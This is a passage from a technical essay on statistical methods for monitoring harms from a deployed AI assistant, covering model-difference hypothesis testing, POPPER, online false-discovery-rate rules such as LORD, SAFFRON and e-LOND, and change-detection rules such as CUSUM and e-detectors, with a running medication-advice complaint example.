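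To test whether the method finds known differences, one experiment compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model instructed to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a Hindu or a narcissist. It covered 36 such personas, four times each, and used the 35 groups of prompts about other personas to look for each one. On average, 34.6 of the 35 groups produced a validated hypothesis, with an average AUC of 0.94.

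Another language model, acting as judge, found that at least one validated hypothesis in every run identified the persona. That is easy to achieve with up to 35 attempts per run, and the judge disagreed with human raters on about a fifth of a sample of 60. The share of groups that recovered the persona is more informative. It averaged 65%, ranging from 88% for someone who wants to influence the world to 10% for someone who opposes LGBTQ rights, a view the model probably did not adopt readily.

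They then studied three real changes to models. Reasoning distillation trained a Llama model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge editing altered ten facts in another Llama model, and unlearning was meant to remove knowledge of Harry Potter from a third. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs. The Persona prompts are questions about whether the model would make certain statements about values and personality, the BOLD prompts are unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, and the TruthfulQA prompts invite common misconceptions.

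| Change | Persona, of 135 | BOLD, of 50 | TruthfulQA, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

The distilled model stayed on topic more and rejected harmful ideas more consistently. The edited model kept bringing up politics in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, perhaps because one edit had made Tirana, the Albanian capital, the city where a man lived when he died. It also endorsed deception and harm more often, although a standard yes-or-no test on the Persona statements had shown almost no change. After unlearning, the third model left more sentences unfinished and made more factual errors on BOLD, although none of those hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter.

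Pope and colleagues validated no hypotheses for unlearning on Persona, and they take this as evidence that the method doesn't invent differences. The result is encouraging, especially since they scored 400 answers per hypothesis there, more than for the other changes. But the two versions of the model were not identical, so the correct number may not have been zero. Comparing a model with itself many times would be a better check, because every validated hypothesis would then be false.

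The choice of discriminator also affects the results. In a comparison on one run, ten unlearning hypotheses across the three sets of prompts passed validation with Qwen as the discriminator, two with GPT-5-nano, and one with Gemini. GPT-5-nano and Gemini may have missed small differences, but a team shouldn't rely on a borderline result from only one discriminator.

A hypothesis can pass the test even if part of it is false. Suppose a hypothesis describes the new version as "wordier and more willing to recommend dangerous doses". The discriminator could separate the versions by length alone, and the hypothesis would pass even if the new version recommended dangerous doses no more often than the old one. A monitoring team should test the claim about dangerous doses separately.

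### POPPER

A hypothesis often has several consequences that a team can check. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system that uses language models to check them. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that science advances by trying to refute claims. POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, for example that a gene has no effect on an immune signal.

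One model proposes a claim that must be true if the null is true, such as that the gene's activity doesn't correlate with the signal across tissues. This model is given the names and descriptions of the data columns but not the data. A *relevance checker*, also a language model, rejects claims that don't follow from the null. Another model then writes and runs code to test the claim and reports a p-value.

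POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value with the formula $e=\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$, where $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. Their worked example fits a $\kappa$ of one half, which gives

$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt p}.$$

If the null is true, this averages at most 1. POPPER multiplies the e-values and stops when the product reaches $1/\alpha$ or it reaches its limit on the number of tests. In the example, the first test had a p-value of 1, which halved the product to 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088, which raised the product to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the fourth, with a p-value of 0.00047, brought the product to 30.8. This exceeded the threshold of 10 set by the 10% false-positive rate that Huang and colleagues allowed.

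The conversion reduces statistical power. At the 10% level, a single test needs a p-value of 0.0025 or lower to reach significance on its own. But the conversion lets the system choose each new test based on earlier results and stop testing at any point.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 published findings from six fields in the DiscoveryBench collection, and on genes thought to regulate two immune signals, interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. The table gives the results in that order. To measure false positives, they shuffled the data columns so that no real relationships remained.

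| Version | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3%, 8.2%, 8.5% | 63.8%, 58.0%, 59.1% |
| Without the relevance checker | 13.4%, 34.0%, 30.0% | 61.0%, 89.7%, 71.7% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1%, 26.4%, 17.3% | 74.1%, 80.0%, 65.0% |

Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, assumes that the tests are independent and that their number is fixed in advance. The table shows how much the guarantee depends on those assumptions and on the relevance checker. The guarantee also depends on the model running the system. The results in the table used Claude 3.5 Sonnet; with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false positive rate rose to 23% on DiscoveryBench and 78% on interleukin-2.

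Nine computational biologists were about as accurate as POPPER on the interleukin-2 task, although the sample was too small to show a modest difference. POPPER was 9.7 times faster. The most common cause of its failures was a misread p-value (36%), and in 17% of failures the test didn't follow from the null hypothesis.

That last mistake would be easy to make in monitoring. In the medication example, let the null be that the update didn't change the model. The replay of 500 prompts had a p-value of 0.13%, which gives an e-value of 13.9. The week with ten complaints had a p-value of 8%, which gives an e-value of 1.8. Their product is 24.5, above the threshold of 20. But a press story could raise the number of complaints even if the model hadn't changed, so the complaint test's p-value isn't valid under this null. If that week also prompted the hypothesis, including it would count the same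 data twice. Only the replay's e-value is valid, and 13.9 is too low for a signal. Shuffling columns also removes the effect of press stories, so the measured error rates don't cover this kind of mistake.

### Leaks that a split does not stop

Duplicate reports can put the same event in both halves of a split. Suppose six people send in the same screenshot. If the team splits their reports at random, both halves will contain at least two of them 78% of the time, and the second half will seem to confirm the first. Splitting by user doesn't help, because six different users sent them. The team has to group reports about the same event and put each group entirely in one half. New reports can have the same problem if people keep sharing the screenshot after the team has written down its hypothesis.

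A random split also can't show what caused an increase in complaints, only that the increase is more than chance. A press story, for example, would raise complaints about equally in both halves of the data.

Whoever proposes the hypothesis may already have seen the validation data. An analyst who has read every complaint can't treat half of them as unseen. Public posts may have been in a language model's training data, so Huang and colleagues require POPPER's models to be trained independently of the test data. For public complaints, the safest choice is to test on posts written after the model's training ended. Test results can also reveal information about the validation data to the proposer. Pope and colleagues, for example, periodically tell their proposer which themes have already passed, so that it looks for new ones. This does little harm here because the next hypothesis is tested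 on answers to a different group of prompts.

The hardest leak to notice is a bias that the proposer and the judge share. Suppose both models tend to rate long answers as risky, and the update made answers longer. The proposer will generate the hypothesis that the new version gives riskier medication advice. The judge's scores on unseen answers will support this hypothesis, and more data will only make the result look more certain. Using models from different companies helps if their biases differ, but they may have learned the same biases from similar training data. A pharmacist can check whether the advice is actually more dangerous by rating some held-out answers blind, as in the replay.

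## Adding, splitting, merging and dropping hypotheses

A team that tests each new hypothesis only on later reports still has to decide how strong the evidence must be. The corrections described so far require the total number of hypotheses, which a monitoring team doesn't know, because someone may read a batch of complaints in June and propose a harm that nobody had thought of in March. *Online multiple testing* sets a threshold for each hypothesis as it arrives and doesn't require the total in advance.

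### A budget for an unknown number of hypotheses

The simplest method is to divide the error budget unequally, as a team can with a fixed list. The team assigns hypothesis $i$ a fraction $\gamma_i$ before seeing any data that will test it, and declares a signal when the hypothesis's evidence reaches $1/(\alpha\gamma_i)$. The FWER stays at or below $\alpha$ if the fractions add up to at most one, even if the list never ends. Statisticians call this *alpha-spending*, and Bonferroni is the special case in which a known number of hypotheses get equal fractions.

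Fractions proportional to $1/i^2$ have a finite sum, so they qualify. The first hypothesis gets 61% of the budget, the second 15%, and the 100th 0.006%. The 100th therefore needs evidence of about 329,000. For an increase like the one in the medication example, that takes about 2,210 reports. If the team had declared all 100 hypotheses at the start and divided the budget equally, it would have needed about 1,320 reports, which would have arrived about four and a half weeks sooner.

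A sequence that falls more slowly treats late hypotheses better and early ones worse. Javanmard and Montanari (2017), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, ran their simulations with

$$\gamma_i=0.077\cdot\frac{\ln(\max(i,2))}{i\,e^{\sqrt{\ln i}}} .$$

The table compares the two sequences, again for a rise from 3% to 5%.

| Hypothesis | Evidence needed, $1/i^2$ | Reports | Evidence needed, slower sequence | Reports |
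|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 33 | 610 | 374 | 1,030 |
| 10th | 3,290 | 1,410 | 5,130 | 1,490 |
| 100th | 329,000 | 2,210 | 48,100 | 1,880 |
| 1,000th | 32.9 million | 3,010 | 519,000 | 2,290 |

A team that expects to test hundreds of hypotheses should choose the slower sequence and avoid one that halves each time. Javanmard and Montanari mention halving as the textbook example and warn that it makes late discoveries very unlikely. In the medication example, the 100th hypothesis would need about 12,600 reports, which would take more than a year to collect.

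### Rules that earn budget back

Alpha-spending only ever uses up budget. In 2008 Foster and Stine proposed *alpha-investing*, in which every signal adds to it. The team starts with a wealth of $W(0)=w_0$. It tests hypothesis $j$ at a level $\alpha_j$, which means raising a signal if the p-value is at most $\alpha_j$, and then updates the wealth:

$$W(j)=\begin{cases}W(j-1)+b_0 & \text{after a signal,}\\[2pt] W(j-1)-\dfrac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

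The team can choose any level that its current wealth covers. In their simulations, Javanmard and Montanari set $w_0$ to 0.5% and $b_0$ to 4.5%, and used half the wealth on the first test after a signal, a third of the remainder on the next, and so on. Under these settings, the first hypothesis needs a p-value of at most 0.25%. If it fails, the second needs at most 0.08%. If the second succeeds, the wealth rises to 4.7% and the third hypothesis needs only 2.4%.

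Signals can allow further tests because the goal has changed from avoiding any false signal to limiting the share of signals that are false. Each signal that is probably real leaves room for a few more mistakes. Foster and Stine proved a limit on a related quantity, the *modified* false discovery rate, which is the expected number of false signals divided by the expected number of signals. This rate can differ greatly from the expected share of false signals when the number of signals varies a lot.

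Javanmard and Montanari's own rule, LORD, stands for "levels based on recent discovery". Each signal starts a new copy of the sequence $\gamma$. An improved version, LORD++, sets

$$\alpha_t=\gamma_t W_0+(\alpha-W_0)\,\gamma_{t-\tau_1}+\alpha\sum_{j\ge2}\gamma_{t-\tau_j},$$

where $\tau_j$ is the position of the $j$-th signal in the list and $W_0$ is the starting wealth. Take an $\alpha$ of 5%, half of it as starting wealth, and fractions proportional to $1/i^2$. If none of the first 99 hypotheses gave a signal, the 100th has a level of about 1 in 660,000. If the 99th did, the 100th has a level of 1.5%, which is ten thousand times as lenient, and the 101st has 0.4%.

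This suits a stream in which real effects come in clusters, but it would be easy to abuse. A team could register a harm it already knows is real, collect the reward, and then test its most doubtful hypothesis. The register should therefore show why each hypothesis was added when it was. Honest ordering can also improve detection. Javanmard and Montanari found that when real effects are rare and the likeliest hypotheses come first, rules of this kind can detect more effects than methods that use all the p-values at once.

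LORD charges for every test, including those of real harms, which can't produce false signals. Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues (2018), in *SAFFRON*, try to charge only for the harmless ones. Nobody knows which those are, but a p-value for a harmless hypothesis exceeds one half about half the time, while a p-value for a real harm seldom does. The rule therefore picks a cut-off $\lambda$, by default one half, and estimates the false share as

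$$\frac{1}{R(t)}\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_j\,\frac{\mathbf 1\{P_j>\lambda\}}{1-\lambda},$$

where $R(t)$ is the number of signals so far. Ten tests at a level of 0.1% use up 1% of the budget under LORD. If only four of the ten p-values are above one half, SAFFRON counts $4\times0.1\%\times2$, or 0.8%. The levels that keep this estimate below $\alpha$ are

$$\alpha_t=\min\{\lambda,\ (1-\lambda)\,s_t\},\qquad s_t=\gamma_{n_0}W_0+\gamma_{n_1}(\alpha-W_0)+\alpha\,(\gamma_{n_2}+\gamma_{n_3}+\cdots).$$

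Here $n_j$ is the number of hypotheses since the $j$-th signal, including the current one but excluding earlier *candidates* (hypotheses with p-values of at most $\lambda$). The count $n_0$ runs from the start, and $s_t$ has one term for each signal so far except the first. Because candidates are excluded, a promising but unsuccessful test doesn't move later hypotheses down the sequence. Setting $\lambda$ equal to the test level gives a version of alpha-investing.

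In Javanmard and Montanari's simulations, with 3,000 independent hypotheses and a 5% target, LORD did particularly well when real effects were rare, and alpha-investing lost power when they were common. In simulations by Ramdas and colleagues, SAFFRON outperformed both, and its advantage usually grew with the number and strength of real effects. Most hypotheses that a monitoring team tests are probably false, so the team should expect a smaller advantage from SAFFRON. SAFFRON's factor of $1-\lambda$ also halves its first few significance levels.

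### Rules for hypotheses that share reports

LORD and SAFFRON are guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when p-values are independent or positively dependent. The p-values for complaint themes may be neither, because a larger share of reports for one theme leaves a smaller share for the others.

Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, remove the assumption with a rule called *e-LOND*. If the team has already raised $R_{t-1}$ signals, hypothesis $t$ gets the level

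$$\alpha_t=\alpha\,\gamma_t\,(R_{t-1}+1)$$

and gives a signal when its e-value $E_t$ reaches $1/\alpha_t$. The proof follows the one for e-BH. When hypothesis $i$ gives a false signal, the list holds at least $R_{i-1}+1$ signals, so this one adds at most $1/(R_{i-1}+1)$ to the false share. That is no more than $\alpha_iE_i/(R_{i-1}+1)=\alpha\gamma_iE_i$, which averages at most $\alpha\gamma_i$, and the fractions add up to at most one.

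In the medication example, nine earlier signals lower the threshold for the 100th hypothesis tenfold, from 329,000 to 32,900. The wait falls from 2,210 reports to about 1,810, which is two weeks.

The p-value rule with the same guarantee must divide its levels by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Xu and Ramdas simulated 1,000 hypotheses, each depending on its neighbours in the list. e-LOND always found more signals than the p-value rule. Once each hypothesis depended on the previous 150 to 250, e-LOND also found more than a version of LORD that was given the related neighbours as input and ignored them. A randomised variant multiplies the evidence threshold by a random number between 0 and 1, which can only add signals. The gain in that simulation was very small, and a company would struggle to explain why it had opened a safety investigation partly by chance.

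e-LOND's sequence is fixed in advance, so it can't respond to what happens. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, let the team stake a proportion $\omega_t$ of whatever budget remains:

$$\alpha_t=\omega_t\,(R_{t-1}+1)\Big(\alpha-\sum_{j<t}\frac{\alpha_j}{R_{j-1}+1}\Big).$$

This is their rule e-LORD. Signals increase the factor $R_{t-1}+1$ but never replenish the budget in the last bracket. Zhang and colleagues recommend first staking a proportion of the order of one divided by the expected number of hypotheses, then raising it after a failure and lowering it after a signal, in steps that shrink over time. With a constant stake of 1% and no earlier signals, the 100th hypothesis in the medication example needs about 1,500 reports, far fewer than 2,210. But the first needs 1,320, and the 1,000th about 3,070. Like SAFFRON, the companion rule e-SAFFRON deducts nothing from the budget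 for tests with fairly strong evidence.

This flexibility requires a stronger assumption. For a harmless hypothesis, e-LORD requires an e-value with an expected value of at most 1 *given all earlier decisions*. Suppose a chance run of complaints has produced a false signal for medication advice. If the e-value for wrong doses counts many of the same complaints, it will probably be high too, so its expected value given the first signal is more than 1. e-LOND would still be valid in this case.

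Kuang, Gang and Xia (2026), in *SCORE*, start from a different kind of waste. The proof of e-LOND treats a signal whose evidence is far above the threshold like one that barely reached it. SCORE measures the excess, $O_j=\max(\alpha_je_j-1,0)$, where $e_j$ is the e-value, and refunds some of it:

$$\alpha_t=\gamma_t(R_{t-1}+1)\Big(\alpha+\sum_{j<t}\frac{\min(O_j,\alpha_j)}{R_{j-1}+1}\Big).$$

The levels are never lower than e-LOND's, but a refund can't exceed the share of the budget that the test used, and late tests use very little. If the nine earlier signals in the medication example were hypotheses 10, 20, ..., 90, full refunds would add 0.9% to the budget and save about two reports. If the first hypothesis had been among the signals, full refunds would save about 80. Kuang and colleagues expect the largest gains when some real effects are very strong and others fall just short of the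 threshold. Their proof relies on the same assumption about earlier decisions as e-LORD, so a team with overlapping themes would give up e-LOND's main advantage for a small saving.

A method from Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026), in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*, improves on e-LOND and still allows any dependence. It considers every set $S$ of hypotheses that might all be harmless. If they were, some share of the signals would be false, and the method accepts the list only if that share is at most $\alpha E_S$, where $E_S$ is the combined evidence against the whole set:

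$$E_S=\gamma_1E_{s_1}+\gamma_2E_{s_2}+\cdots\qquad\text{for } S=\{s_1<s_2<\cdots\}.$$

Let $\mathcal R$ be the set of earlier signals and $R$ their number. Solving the condition for the newest hypothesis gives

$$\alpha_t=\min_{S:\,D(S)>0}\frac{\alpha\,\gamma_{|S|+1}(R+1)}{D(S)},\qquad D(S)=1+|S\cap\mathcal R|-\alpha E_S(R+1),$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of earlier hypotheses, including the empty one. With fractions proportional to $1/i^2$, the first hypothesis needs evidence of 33. Once it has that, e-LOND asks for 66 from the second, while the closed rule asks for 16. In the medication example that saves about 240 reports. Earlier hypotheses with strong evidence no longer count against later ones, so the new hypothesis doesn't have to move down the sequence for them.

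Finding the level for hypothesis $t$ takes a number of steps proportional to $t^2$. Xu and colleagues also give a faster variant that needs only about $\ln t$ steps. A monitoring team with a few hundred hypotheses could run either version.

### Hypotheses that stay open for weeks

All these rules were designed for a stream in which each hypothesis arrives with complete data and gets a decision at once. But harm hypotheses take time to test, so the tests overlap. If the team registers two a week and each test takes about ten weeks, about twenty are open at any time.

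*Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses* (Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan, 2018) shows that a team that ignores this can get too many false signals. Suppose the team sets each level from the completed tests alone and starts 50 tests before any has finished. All 50 get the level meant for the first hypothesis, which is 3% under the $1/i^2$ sequence, so the team should expect 1.5 false signals if nothing is wrong. In the paper's simulation of LORD with a 5% target, this shortcut kept the false discovery rate below 5% only when at least 40% of the hypotheses were real effects.

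Their remedy gives each new test a *conflict set*, which holds every test that is still running and every recent one whose data may be related. The rule assumes the worst about these tests, namely that they will use up budget and produce no signals. For LORD, the requirement becomes

$$\frac{\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_j}{\max\big(1,\ \text{signals outside the conflict set}\big)}\le\alpha .$$

Every test that has started counts in the numerator, but only signals outside the conflict set count in the denominator. As the conflict sets grow, the rule approaches plain alpha-spending. Zrnic and colleagues fix a test's level when it starts because many sequential tests need the level for their stopping rule. In the medication example, signals raised after the test of the 100th hypothesis starts can't increase that test's level.

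An e-process doesn't need its threshold in advance, since the team can compare the running evidence with any number on any day. The online version of e-BH from Fischer and colleagues uses this freedom. At each time, the team finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ hypotheses satisfy

$$E_i\ \ge\ \frac{1}{k\,\alpha\,\gamma_i},$$

and all hypotheses that satisfy it for that $k$ are signals. With equal fractions and a fixed list, this is ordinary e-BH. Unlike e-LOND, it lets later signals help earlier hypotheses. The fifth hypothesis, for instance, needs evidence of 822 on its own but only 82 as one of ten signals. If it has been sitting at 100 since April, it becomes a signal when the others come in. Online e-BH finds everything e-LOND would find, and in simulations it found substantially more when the effects were weak.

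Fischer and colleagues assume that each e-value is fixed once it arrives, so a signal is permanent. In monitoring, the evidence keeps changing and might fall after a signal. The team can therefore close a hypothesis on the day it gives a signal and keep its evidence at that day's value. Each false signal then still adds at most $\alpha\gamma_i$ times its evidence on that day to the false share, so the argument for e-LOND still applies. Keeping that day's value is more cautious than using each hypothesis's highest evidence ever, which can break the guarantee. However, it requires e-processes that remain valid when the team looks at all the themes to decide when to stop.

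Fischer and colleagues also guarantee a limit on the expected value of the highest share of false entries the list ever reaches, so the team can stop and publish whenever it likes, for instance after its hundredth signal. LORD's guarantee holds only at times fixed beforehand. Fischer and colleagues describe another version with a deadline for each hypothesis, for teams that must decide within, say, six months.

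Sometimes a team only needs to know how many of its suspected harms are real. Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values*, study rules that give a lower bound on the number of real effects in any group of hypotheses, with all the bounds correct together 95% of the time. To conclude that a group contains at least one real harm, a team using such a rule has to reject the claim that the whole group is harmless. As new hypotheses arrive, these claims cover more data and the bounds must remain correct, so each claim needs a test that stays valid whenever the team stops. They prove that any rule that can't be improved must be built from such tests, and hence from e-values, even if its designer started from p-values.

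Their example has five hypotheses with e-values of 5, 4, 0.8, 0.5 and 14, which the method multiplies as they come in. After two, the product reaches the threshold of 20, so at least one of the first two is real. The method then removes the largest e-value, the 5. After the fifth, the product of the other four is 22.4, so at least two of the five are real. No single e-value reaches 20, and e-BH would raise no signals. A monitoring team might well pause an update if it knew that at least two of five suspected harms were real, even if it couldn't yet say which. As before, multiplying requires each e-value to be valid given the earlier ones, so the five themes shouldn't share reports.

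### Rules for changing the set

When the team registers a *new hypothesis*, its evidence starts at 1, and only later reports count. The team can also choose the hypothesis's fraction of the budget then, based on everything that has happened so far, as long as the fractions never add up to more than one.

When the team *splits off a narrower hypothesis*, the new one cannot inherit its parent's evidence. Suppose the evidence for "harmful medication advice" has reached 400, almost entirely because of complaints about adults' painkillers, and the team registers "wrong doses for children" with a threshold of 2,000. If the new hypothesis's evidence starts at 1, the risk of a false alarm is at most 1 in 2,000. If it starts at 400, the bound rises to 400 in 2,000, or 20%, even though none of that evidence concerned children. The parent stays open and keeps its own fraction.

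*Merging* hypotheses is risky because a weighted average of e-values is an e-value only for the claim that all the merged nulls are true. Suppose the team tolerates wrong doses in 0.5% of reports and misspelled drug names in 1%. Wrong doses then rise to 0.9% and misspellings fall to 0.2%. The average of the two e-values will eventually give a signal, correctly, because wrong doses are above their limit. But the two harms together make up at most 1.1% of reports, below the combined limit of 1.5%. The team has to register a new hypothesis if it wants to claim that drug errors as a whole have become more common.

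True duplicates are an exception, since their nulls are the same. The team can add up their evidence weighted by their fractions and raise a signal when

$$\gamma_aE_a+\gamma_bE_b\ \ge\ \frac1\alpha .$$

Suppose hypotheses 10 and 12 are two wordings of the same complaint, with evidence of 2,000 and 2,400. Neither would give a signal alone, because their thresholds are 3,290 and 4,740. Together they do, because their weighted sum is 22.3, which is above 20. The team should count this as one signal, because counting it twice would lower the thresholds for the other hypotheses.

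Changing the definition creates a new hypothesis with a new number, but a team can replace the labeller and keep the same hypothesis if the claim stays the same. To do this, the team measures the new labeller's error rates, sets the tolerated share of labelled reports before the new labeller reads any incoming reports, and continues from the current evidence. It must not relabel the reports it has already counted.

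*Dropping* a weak hypothesis does not free its share of the false-alarm budget, because it has already had a chance to cause a false alarm. For example, a team might test one hypothesis at a time with an evidence threshold of 20. Whenever the evidence falls to 0.5, it drops the hypothesis and gives the whole 5% to a new one. Each false hypothesis then has up to about a 2.6% chance of reaching 20 before it falls to 0.5. The risk of at least one false alarm can reach 23% after about ten replacements and 65% after forty.

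A team gains nothing statistically by dropping a hypothesis, because the budget is already used up. If the labelling is automatic, the team can leave the test running and stop reading the complaints. But a test with very low evidence is slow to react if the harm changes later. The team can then register the hypothesis again, with evidence of 1, a new fraction and only new reports.

### A sample register

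Anyone who checks the work later can use a register to see that the team followed these rules. This one shows how the medication example might stand on 1 June, with an update on 2 March, fractions proportional to $1/i^2$, and online e-BH at 5%.

| No. | Registered | Claim: share of reports is above | Fraction of budget | Evidence needed alone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March | 3% for harmful medication advice | 60.8% | 33 | Signal on 23 March, at 41 |
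| 2 | 2 March | 2% for flattery of risky plans | 15.2% | 132 | Open, at 6 |
| 3 | 16 March | 1% for invented court cases | 6.8% | 296 | Dropped on 1 June, at 0.04; no refund |
| 4 | 30 March | 0.5% for wrong doses for children | 3.8% | 526 | Signal on 4 May, at 410 |
| 5 | 6 April | 3% for dangerous advice about prescription drugs | 2.4% | 822 | Closed on 20 April as a duplicate of no. 1 |
| 6 | 1 June | 1% for invented court cases or statutes | 1.7% | 1,184 | Open, at 1 |

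Hypothesis 4 is narrower than hypothesis 1, and its value started at 1 on its own start date. Alone, it would have needed to reach 526 to count as a signal. It counted as one at 410 because hypothesis 1 was already a signal, and the threshold for the second of two signals is 263. Hypothesis 6 replaces hypothesis 3 with a wider definition, so its value starts again and it gets the next fraction.

The full entry for each hypothesis should also include its exact wording, the labeller's version, how the team sets its bets, and the reports that suggested the idea. The team records all of this before the first new report arrives. A date is unreliable if anyone can edit it later, so it helps to keep the register in a system that records every change.

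### When the budget runs out

Under the $1/i^2$ sequence, the first 100 hypotheses, about a year's worth at two a week, receive 99.4% of the budget. The logarithm reduces the effect for common themes. After ten years, the 1,040th hypothesis would need about 3,020 reports, or 15 weeks, to detect a rise like the one in medication complaints. Detecting the same rise in a theme one tenth as common would take about three years, and the product may no longer exist by then. Zhang and colleagues call this loss of power *α-death* and offer variants of e-LORD and e-SAFFRON for long streams.

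The team can shorten these waits by resetting the budget every January. At the end of the tenth year, this saves about four weeks for the common theme and 41 weeks for the rare one. However, the limit on false alarms then applies to each year rather than to the whole decade. If nothing is ever wrong, a 5% risk of a false alarm each year adds up to a risk of about 40% over ten years. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if separate runs each limit the modified false discovery rate, the limit still holds when a team pools their lists, which is not guaranteed for the ordinary rate. Even with the modified rate, this works only when signals are plentiful, because their formula never lets the number of signals in the denominator fall below one. That minimum is applied ten times over ten quiet years, but only once to the pooled list.

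A team that resets should set the reset dates years in advance and keep the existing evidence and thresholds for hypotheses that are still open. If it resets whenever the thresholds seem too high, it has no limit on false alarms.

A *decaying-memory* error rate does the same thing gradually. It multiplies each signal's weight by a factor $d$, slightly below 1, every time a new hypothesis arrives, and limits the expected value of

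$$\frac{\sum_{j\le t}d^{\,t-j}\,\mathbf 1\{j\text{ is a false signal}\}}{\sum_{j\le t}d^{\,t-j}\,\mathbf 1\{j\text{ is a signal}\}},$$

taken as zero if there are no signals. With a $d$ of 0.99, a signal from 100 hypotheses ago counts for 0.37 and one from 500 ago for less than 0.01. Old successes then stop making it easier for new hypotheses to pass, which is an improvement. But old mistakes fade as well. If a false signal led the developer to block a useful feature in the first year, users still can't use it in the fifth, and by then the error rate hardly counts it.

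Before giving up the long-run promise, a team can reserve part of the budget for severe harms. Suppose it runs two sequences from the start, one for severe harms and one for everything else, with half the budget each. In the medication example, halving the budget means every hypothesis needs about 120 more reports. But if only one hypothesis in ten concerns a severe harm, the 100th hypothesis overall may be only the tenth in the severe sequence. It then needs evidence of 6,580 instead of 329,000, which takes about 1,530 reports instead of 2,210. For the rarer theme, the wait falls from 114 weeks to 79. The limit on false alarms still covers every hypothesis the team ever tests.

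## Detecting harms that begin or change after monitoring starts

The sequential tests described so far work best when the harm is already present when the test begins. Many harms start later, for instance when a developer ships an update in the eleventh week or people gradually find a new use for the assistant. By then, a test that has run since the first week has gathered a lot of evidence that nothing is wrong, and new complaints have to outweigh all of it.

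### Evidence lost in quiet weeks

In the medication example, complaints about medication advice make up 2% of reports in a quiet period, below the tolerated 3%. With the fixed stake of 0.687, the logarithm of the evidence then changes per report by

$$0.02\ln\frac{0.05}{0.03}+0.98\ln\frac{0.95}{0.97}\approx-0.0102.$$

After ten quiet weeks, or 2,000 reports, the logarithm of the evidence has fallen by about 20.4, leaving the evidence at 1.4 billionths. If an update then raises the share to 5%, the logarithm grows by 0.00575 per report, so the test needs about 3,550 reports to return to its starting point and then the usual 520 to reach the threshold of 20. The signal arrives about 20 weeks after the update instead of 2.6, and each additional quiet week before the update would add another 1.8 weeks to the delay.

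The betting test that learns its stake loses less, because its stake falls towards zero while medication complaints are scarce. By the bound given earlier, it loses at most 8.4 on the logarithmic scale over 2,000 quiet reports. But its stake also adjusts more slowly the longer the test has run. The first medication complaint pushes the stake straight to 1, while a complaint after ten quiet weeks moves it by only about 0.05.

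### Cumulative sums and e-detectors

*Change detection* is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. Its standard tool is the *cumulative-sum rule*, or CUSUM, which doesn't let old evidence for the null count against a new harm. Let $L_w$ be the factor by which week $w$ multiplies the evidence. In the medication example, it is 0.13 for a normal week with four complaints and 3.2 for a week with ten. CUSUM starts at zero and computes

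$$M_w=L_w\cdot\max(M_{w-1},\,1).$$

The *Shiryaev-Roberts* rule is a close relative:

$$M_w=L_w\cdot(M_{w-1}+1).$$

In the betting game, the gambler opens a new account with \$1 every week and never closes the old ones, so an account opened in the week the harm begins has no earlier losses to make up. Shiryaev-Roberts adds up the balances of all the accounts, and CUSUM uses only the largest.

Here is what happens if ten weeks with exactly four complaints each are followed by weeks with ten:

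| Week | Complaints | Test begun in week 1 (billionths) | CUSUM | Shiryaev-Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 11 | 10 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 12 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 15 |
| 13 | 10 | 43 | 31 | 49 |
| 14 | 10 | 137 | 99 | 159 |

At this rate, the original test would reach 20 in week 31.

The classical versions of both rules need to know how the data behave before and after the change. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, removed that requirement by building the sums from e-processes, one started at each point in time. They define an *e-detector* as a non-negative running measure $M$ that satisfies, whenever one stops,

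$$\mathbb E[M_\tau]\le\mathbb E[\tau]$$

if nothing ever changes, where $\tau$ is the stopping time. Unlike an e-process, an e-detector may grow with time, because each week adds a new account worth at most \$1 on average.

Suppose the team raises an alarm in week $N$, when $M$ first reaches $b$. Then $b\le\mathbb E[M_N]\le\mathbb E[N]$, so the average wait for a false alarm is at least $b$ weeks. A team that accepts one false alarm a year can set the threshold at 52. If the true share is 5%, an account opened in the week the harm began reaches 52 after about 690 reports, or 3.4 weeks, whichever week that was.

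With the same threshold, Shiryaev-Roberts raises an alarm at least as early as CUSUM, because the sum of the accounts is never smaller than the largest account. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend Shiryaev-Roberts when a team can't work out a lower threshold for CUSUM. Working one out requires knowing how reports behave in quiet times, for example from a long archive that is still representative.

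Both rules also assume that the team can specify a normal level, here a share of at most 3%. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proposes a framework for cases where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown, as they would be for a theme with no history.

### What an average time between false alarms allows

Statisticians call the average wait for a false alarm the *average run length*. Setting a minimum average run length gives a weaker guarantee than limiting the risk of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, because a false alarm is certain to come eventually if the average wait is finite.

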